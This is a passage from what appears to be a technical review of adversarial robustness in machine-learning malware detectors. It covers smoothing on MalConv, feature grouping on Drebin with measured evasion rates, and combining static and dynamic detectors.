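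The experiment with MalConv is even less relevant to evasion. With 40% of the bytes corrupted, ordinary MalConv fell to 65.54% accuracy while the smoothed version kept 94.76%. But ordinary MalConv still caught all the malware, and its errors were false alarms on corrupted benign files. On unaltered files, smoothing lowered the share of malware caught from 99.26% to 97.11%.

The proof behind the certificate does not cover the method Giri and colleagues use. They calculate the certified distance with a formula that earlier researchers proved for Gaussian noise added to every input number, but their method adds noise to only some features and sets others to zero. In their worked example, the guarantee extends to a distance of 0.23 in feature space. If the features include file size in bytes without rescaling, adding one byte to a file exceeds that distance.

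### Grouping features by what a program does

Removing a shortcut from the input might be better than stabilising a detector that relies on it. Bostani, Zhao and Moonsamy (2024) tried to remove shortcuts from Drebin's features in *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Android Malware Detection*. They reasoned that attackers add harmless material unrelated to what the malware does, so a detector should respond to groups of related features instead of single ones.

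They grouped features that tend to occur together in the training apps, and replaced each group with a single yes-or-no feature. If *x<sub>j</sub>* is 1 when an app has feature *j* and 0 when it doesn't, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is that feature's weight within its group, the new feature is switched on when

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\sum_j w_jx_j\big)}>\theta .$$

The left side rises with the sum, so the sum must be large enough to meet the condition. With θ = 0.8, for example, it must exceed 1.39. If every weight were 0.5, an app would need three features from the group, and an attacker who added only one or two would change nothing.

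The next table compares the result with ordinary Drebin and two other defences. Feature selection keeps only the 500 most influential features, and Sec-SVM spreads the classifier's weights more evenly. All four detectors wrongly flagged between 1.0% and 1.4% of benign apps. The last four columns give the share of altered malware that each detector still caught. In the transferred attacks, the attacker designed the changes against ordinary Drebin and hoped they would also fool the other detectors.

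| Detector | Unaltered malware caught | PK-Greedy, transferred | EvadeDroid, transferred | PK-Greedy, direct | EvadeDroid, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Drebin | 87.2% | 0.0% | 26.8% | 0.0% | 26.8% |
| Feature selection | 79.5% | 30.7% | 49.8% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| Sec-SVM | 77.0% | 97.6% | 72.1% | 6.6% | 31.9% |
| Grouped features | 77.5% | 97.9% | 94.6% | 13.8% | 87.0% |

Grouping appears to stop nearly all transferred attacks, but only 13.8% of attacks by someone who knows about the groups and targets them directly. That attacker had to add 86 features on average, compared with 9 for ordinary Drebin. EvadeDroid's result was weaker partly because it could query the detector only ten times per app.

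However, the grouped detector missed 22.5% of unaltered malware instead of 12.8%, or 485 more of the 5,000 malicious test apps. Accuracy on unaltered apps fell only from 96.7% to 95.1% because five sixths of the test apps were benign.

Bostani and colleagues also tested one shortcut directly. Many benign apps in the training data request permission to use the internet. When the researchers added this permission to malware that lacked it, the share that ordinary Drebin detected fell from 96.4% to 86.3%, while the grouped detector was unaffected.

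It is less clear that the groups represent what an app does. In ordinary Drebin, the strongest sign of a benign app was the web address of Google's store, one of the shortcuts Arp and colleagues found. In the new version, it was a group of seven features, which Bostani and colleagues consider related to functionality. But three of the seven are web addresses of Alibaba and its shopping site Taobao, and three more are screen names from one software component. The group could just as well identify apps from one company, since features that occur together may share only an origin.

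Image networks can't use this method directly because nothing in a byteplot corresponds to a permission or a function call. A developer would first have to extract these features from the program, which removes the main convenience of working from an image.

### Combining detectors

Peters and Farhat conclude that image classifiers are best for sorting large numbers of files quickly, and that nobody should use one alone. They recommend adding other static and dynamic methods, but did not test a combination.

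The main argument for this division of labour is speed. At 4.7 milliseconds per file, their image classifier could process the 680,000 new samples VirusTotal receives each day in under an hour. Running each sample for three minutes would keep more than 1,400 machines busy around the clock, but only about 70 would be needed if the classifier passed on just 5% of the files.

The benefit of a second stage that runs files depends on which files it receives. If it runs only the files that the image classifier flags, it can correct false alarms but cannot catch malware that the classifier missed. Catching that malware requires also running some files that look benign, such as those with an unfamiliar packer or the very large ones that STAMINA could not handle well.

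Two detectors catch more malware than one if a file is flagged whenever either detector flags it. Suppose each misses 20% of malware and wrongly flags 0.1% of benign files. If their errors were independent, the pair would miss 4% and wrongly flag about 0.2%. But static detectors tend to fail on the same files. Packing can hide what both an image classifier and a feature-based detector rely on, so an attacker may defeat both with one tool. A detector that monitors the program as it runs is more likely to fail on different files, though malware can evade that as well.

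The available measurements come from combinations of static methods. In Basciano and colleagues' padding test, the combined score was more robust than either of its parts, but both parts use the same description, and the padding weakened both.
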